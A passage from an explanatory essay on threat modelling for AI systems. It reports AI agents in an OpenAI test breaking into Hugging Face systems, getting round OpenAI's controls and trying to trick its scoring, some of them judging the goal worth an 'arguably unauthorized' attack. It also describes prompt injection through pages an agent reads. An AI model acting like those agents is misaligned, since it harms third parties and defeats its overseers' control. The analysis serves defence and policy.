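The agents clearly had aims in the sense that they kept working towards a result when their first route was blocked, though a model may not have aims in the way that a person does. They were trying to get data that Hugging Face was keeping private, and they didn't have to dislike Hugging Face to do that.

Forlini reported in July that the models may not even have thought they were cheating. The reasoning OpenAI published in August shows that some agents did consider whether they were allowed to do it. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and still saw the goal as a reason to continue. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". According to Greenblatt, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. It therefore makes more sense to call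 the agents that joined adversaries than to call every copy of the model one.

Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it used a destructive cloud command, it only simulated the result. This is good evidence against malice, but the agents were still adversaries because they were breaking in. They were also OpenAI's adversaries, since they got around its controls and tried to trick its scoring while working on a task OpenAI had given them.

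The staff who ran the test were in much the same position as a red team whose tools had escaped. Nothing in either company's account suggests they meant to attack anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI announced its involvement the day after its investigators made the connection, which a company trying to get away with an intrusion would be unlikely to do.

A company can be at fault without being an adversary, as Tesla was when the Florida jury found it at fault. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't monitoring this test. Outsiders can't easily judge how careless this was, because Greenblatt's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

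In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that disabled thousands of computers. Morris also said his experiment had gone wrong, but he had deliberately sent the worm into other people's computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended the access, not the damage. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff intended neither the access nor the damage. The decision to access the systems came from the agents, which prosecutors can't charge.

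Schneier also says there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is probably right. The actions in Hugging Face's logs would have been the same, but people would have assumed that someone had ordered the attack.

### The European Commission's response

The European Commission can act without showing that anyone was an adversary. The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, and a company can fail to do that without meaning any harm.

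The Commission was already looking into an earlier incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported in September that thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

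On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission hadn't announced any by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

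The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing in October how far the law reaches. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That seems the better reading as policy, though the text may not allow it. A research exemption is easiest to justify when the research stays inside the laboratory, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

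## What belongs in an adversary model, and what does a wrong one cost?

Whoever writes a threat model has to name the likely attackers before an attack, whereas investigators could use logs to identify who had attacked Hugging Face. If the model leaves out a real attacker or describes an unrealistic one, defenders will protect the wrong things. Treating everyone as a suspect is also a mistake, because it turns away people who mean no harm.

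### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, examines any photograph and either pays or refuses. The shop wants to protect its money, but it also owes refunds to customers whose goods arrived broken, so the threat model should cover threats to those customers as well.

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), describe an adversary by seven properties: their role in the system, their objective, whether they only observe or also break the rules, whether they adapt to the model's replies, what they know about the model, how often they can query it, and what they know about its training data.

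That is a good technical description, but it includes money only as a limit on queries and leaves out who gets hurt. A shop needs both, so the table below adds them. It omits training data, which few refund fraudsters care about.

| Actor | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget | After a refusal | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused customer | A refund for a real problem, perhaps on the wrong order | Own account | Hardly any | A few minutes | Rephrases, pleads or gives up | Usually the customer |
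| Bargain-hunter | A refund they aren't owed | Own account | The published policy and tips from forums | An evening | Tries another story, then stops | The shop |
| Fraud ring | As many false refunds as possible | Many accounts, some stolen | Whatever earlier attempts revealed | Whatever the fraud will repay | Changes story and account | The shop and the owners of stolen accounts |
| Rival's bot | The shop's refund rules | The public chat | How such agents usually work | The price of the queries | Slows down and spreads out its queries | The shop |
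| Red team | Weaknesses to report | What the contract allows | Possibly the agent's full instructions | A fee and a deadline | Tries another method | Nobody, if it stays within scope |
| The shop, facing a consumer regulator | To pass an inspection while refusing valid claims | Complete control | Everything | Up to what the refused refunds are worth | Changes what the regulator sees, or complies | Customers owed money |

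The shop's staff are unlikely to write the last row themselves, so the regulator needs its own threat model. If the agent paid inspectors' test accounts promptly and stalled everyone else, the shop would be doing roughly what Uber did in Portland.

Honest customers also try again after a refusal, so a second attempt doesn't reliably distinguish them from fraudsters. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives users a reason to repeat them with a plea such as "I will get fired if you don't help". A shop that treated a second attempt as a sign of fraud would wrongly flag many confused customers. The same story about the same vase from twenty accounts would be much better evidence.

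Rescorla also lists parties that the table leaves out. The company that supplies the AI model could misuse customers' data, and outside systems could feed the agent false information. If the agent reads a parcel carrier's tracking page, anyone who can change that page can try to instruct the agent.

Software can do some of this work. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool in which a system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one threat actor at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The tool then ranks possible attacks by how feasible they are for that actor and how much damage they would do. The researchers tried it on six systems, including one that scores customer feedback for an online shop. The owner still has to think of the actor. The tool also estimates success rates from published research, so its ranking depends on how realistic that research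 was.

### When two of them work together

The table treats each actor separately, but they could cooperate. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which one attack's results improve another. In their example, someone sends a model many queries to find a single input that fools it. The failed queries are no use to that person, but someone else could use them to copy the model, so the two could share the cost or trade the results.

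The rival and the fraud ring could make a similar deal. The ring could learn from the bot's logs which claims the agent pays, then use its stolen accounts to file such claims. The shop would then face an opponent with the rival's knowledge and the ring's access, which neither row describes.

Duddu and colleagues tested several such partnerships. In one experiment, an attacker practised on stand-in models, then tried to work out whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a target model's training data. On a set of celebrity photographs, the attacker guessed correctly 70% of the time after training the stand-ins independently, compared with 50% for random guessing. When a partner made copies of the target model for the attacker to use as stand-ins, the attacker guessed correctly 98% or 99% of the time.

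Other partnerships between attackers fail, as when one poisoned a model before the other copied it. The poisoning made the copy worse, and on the harder of two image collections the copy's accuracy fell from 56% to about 35%. But the poisoning had damaged the original at least as badly, so this mostly shows that an attacker gains little by stealing a damaged model.

An attacker also doesn't need a partner if they already have what the partner would supply. A former employee who remembers the refund agent's instructions wouldn't need the rival's logs. A red team's report could be just as useful to a thief, so the shop should guard it.

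Duddu and colleagues say their method for predicting collusion relies on correlations and expert judgement, and these laboratory results don't show that criminals collude against models in these ways. But criminals already sell one another stolen data and AI keys, so a trade in tricks that work on refund agents wouldn't be surprising.

### What an attempt is worth

If an attempt at a false refund costs c, succeeds with probability p and pays G, its average profit is

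pG − c

which is positive when p is greater than c/G. If an attempt costs $2 and a false refund pays $50, fraud pays above a success rate of 4%. If the shop lets the agent pay no more than $20 and sends larger claims to a person, that threshold rises to 10%. The cap makes fraud less attractive without making the agent any better at spotting lies, though honest customers with larger claims have to wait longer.

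Finding a method that works also costs attackers money. Suppose the ring spends $200 discovering a story that succeeds 30% of the time, and can use it 30 times before the shop notices and fixes the problem a week later. Without the cap, each attempt earns an average of $13, so the ring makes $390, a profit of $190 after the initial $200. With the cap, each attempt earns an average of $4, so the ring makes $120 and loses $80. The cap and the quick repair together make the fraud unprofitable, even though the story still works 30% of the time.

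Collusion can make the search profitable again. If ten rings split its $200 cost and each makes 30 attempts that week, each spends $20 and earns $120. The shop's best hope is that 300 similar claims are easier to notice than 30.

The calculation fits the fraud ring much better than the other actors. A bargain-hunter may stop out of embarrassment, or because losing the account would be a nuisance. The rival isn't seeking refunds, so capping them won't stop its bot, but limiting queries might.

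Whether attacks on AI systems are getting harder depends on whether they are compared with earlier attacks or with the work of defending against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have significantly increased the effort it takes to get around their safeguards. But an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

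A stronger safeguard can deter some attackers even when the defender's costs grow faster than theirs. Suppose the cost of breaking a safeguard rises from $100 to $1,000 while the cost of building it rises from $10,000 to $1 million. Some criminals will give up because an attack costs ten times as much, but the defender now spends $1,000 for every dollar the attacker spends, up from $100.

### Knocking over the stop sign

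For several years, much research on evasion assumed an attacker that few businesses would recognise. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at papers that proposed defences against tiny changes to a picture, and found that more than fifty used much the same rules. The attacker received a random picture that the model normally got right, and could alter it only very slightly. The researchers were therefore measuring the worst-case loss, described in the last section, over a very small set of changes.

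Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers would have to obey those rules. In one popular example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But that attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides the sign from every car. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because viewers who want to see the fight don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable.

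The usual mathematical limit on the size of a change wasn't a good measure of what people notice either. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it alters so many pixel values that it counts as a large change.

The fraud ring has far more freedom than those rules allow. Its photograph of a broken vase only has to look genuine, so the ring can photograph any broken vase or generate a picture of one with AI. A defence that looks for subtle alterations to a real photograph could miss both. The ring might also skip the photograph and send back an empty box. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker has an easier route than fooling the model, the researchers' game may leave out something important about that system's security.

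They want anyone who claims to improve security to give at least one realistic example of the attacker. They don't object to studying tiny changes for other reasons, such as learning how models work, and they accept that researchers should think about future threats.

Many academic attacks depend on a gradient, which shows the small changes to an input that would increase a model's error fastest. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared this research with practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from such an attack. The cropped and blurred phishing pages mentioned earlier come from the same study.

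Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's time. Researchers usually counted queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

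Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam defences had several layers, and the early ones blocked attacks that relied on large numbers of queries. Senders also got no immediate verdict, which made it hard to learn from failure. An attack that works on a single model in a laboratory may never reach that model in practice.

In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues qualified the claim in their paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients." They asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

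### Does research match practice now?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against systems that watch networks for intruders, because outsiders can't see such a system's parameters and it isn't designed to answer their queries. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

Some published success rates are also too high. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for attackers who see only a model's answers. The paper found that these methods worked less well against real cloud services, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in how earlier studies measured success.

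Poisoning has also been more common in laboratories than outside them, apart from the artists and activists who do it openly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, describes tests on models from public repositories. The tests found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, though the report treats the crude attempts that were found as an early warning.

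*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could follow a similar strategy by making random changes and keeping the ones that help most. On this view, the academic gradient attack is a faster version of something a patient criminal could do anyway. That is a good reason to test defences with gradients, but a weaker reason to expect such attacks soon, because the slower method needs more attempts and the criminal has to pay for them.

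Research and practice are closer on prompt injection. In 2026 Google searched an archive of public web pages for known prompt-injection patterns. According to SecurityWeek, it found harmless pranks, attempts to influence search results, text meant to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, partly because attackers are using AI agents to cut their costs.

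Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive gains two to three billion pages a month. However, Google left out social media, and a search for known patterns tends to miss new ones.

Incident records have a similar bias. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study that collected 89 real attack scenarios from two public databases, and warns that many attacks go unreported or come to light late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that incident reports rarely establish whether AI caused a change in attacks. Crude attacks are probably over-represented in these records because they are easier to notice. So the shop should expect mostly simple fraud, but a lack of sophisticated cases in the records doesn't prove that none have succeeded.

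### The 99,990 false alarms

A company that worries about missing an attacker may decide to suspect everyone. Suppose it handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious, and has a detector that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but it produces

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 true alarms

0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If the company closed the account behind every flagged conversation, it would punish about 105 innocent people for each guilty one, assuming each conversation came from a different person.

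Catching every malicious conversation would add only 50 true alarms. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 1,000 false alarms and making about half of all alarms true. Even that rate is a problem for a very large service. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was handling over two billion queries a day in 2025. If nearly all of them were innocent, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.01% would raise about 200,000 false alarms a day.

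The true share of malicious users is hard to find. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts doesn't report the total number of accounts, so we can't calculate the share from it.

When Google searched the web for prompt injection attacks, its early experiments produced an overwhelming number of false positives. Many were examples in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles on the subject. A filter that blocked every match would have blocked much of the material that teaches people how to defend themselves.

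Google had its Gemini model and human reviewers check the matches. A second check can help a lot. If a second detector were as accurate as the one in the example but made unrelated mistakes, about 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain after both checks. In practice the mistakes are often related, since an article that quotes an attack can trigger false alarms in two similar detectors.

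The 95% catch rate is also likely to fall once attackers start testing the detector. A fraud ring will learn which phrases raise an alarm and avoid them, while confused customers, who don't know the detector exists, will keep using them. Unless the company keeps updating the detector, a growing share of the alarms will be about innocent people.

A poor detector can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. The shop could have a person look at flagged claims, which would delay an honest customer only briefly. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

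### Verified access

Detection is hardest with dual-use requests, since a defender and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Anthropic has begun to consider who is asking, too. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models automatically block prohibited requests, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Its Cyber Verification Program handles requests that both attackers and defenders might make, and lets people doing defensive work continue. As the toxin cases showed, Anthropic favours a similar limit on its most capable biology tools.

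Verification can reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose 10,000 people want help with software exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. The detector from the earlier example would flag 95 of the malicious people and 99 honest ones, so about half of its alarms would be true. If 8,000 of the honest people verify themselves, the detector only has to screen the other 2,000. It still flags 95 malicious people but only 19 honest ones, so 83% of its alarms are true.

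The example assumes that no malicious people get verified, which is optimistic. Verification can establish someone's name and employer, but not what they plan to do. The extortionist who collected bug bounties might have had a convincing record of security work, and a verified user's key can be stolen. If verified users face fewer safeguards, thieves will also have more reason to steal their keys.

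It also leaves 1,900 honest people unverified. As with the vetting of outside testers, those left out are likely to include capable people with no institution to vouch for them and people in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Established companies can have trouble too. Verification would have prevented the refusals that Hugging Face's investigators met, but only if Hugging Face had completed it before the attack or could have done so within hours.

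Verified users give up some privacy, because the AI company can connect their real names to the weaknesses they are investigating. According to Rescorla, the company may misuse this data, suffer a breach or have to hand the data over. For example, a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. Someone who investigates a government's spyware might reasonably decide that verification is too risky.

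The main argument against relying on verification is that sophisticated attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rescorla says users can remove these models' refusal training fairly easily, with little loss in the models' abilities, and that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. On this view, keeping capable attackers away from AI isn't practical, and governments should focus on limiting the harm attackers do with it.

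Rescorla is probably right about well-funded attackers, but the argument doesn't make verification pointless. Rescorla also says that attackers who switch to open models have to supply their own computing power and accept slightly weaker results. That won't stop a spy agency, but it may stop a criminal whose fraud barely makes money. The best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the best closed models. Verified defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model. Defenders excluded from the programme can use open models too, as Hugging Face did, but they don't get the head start.
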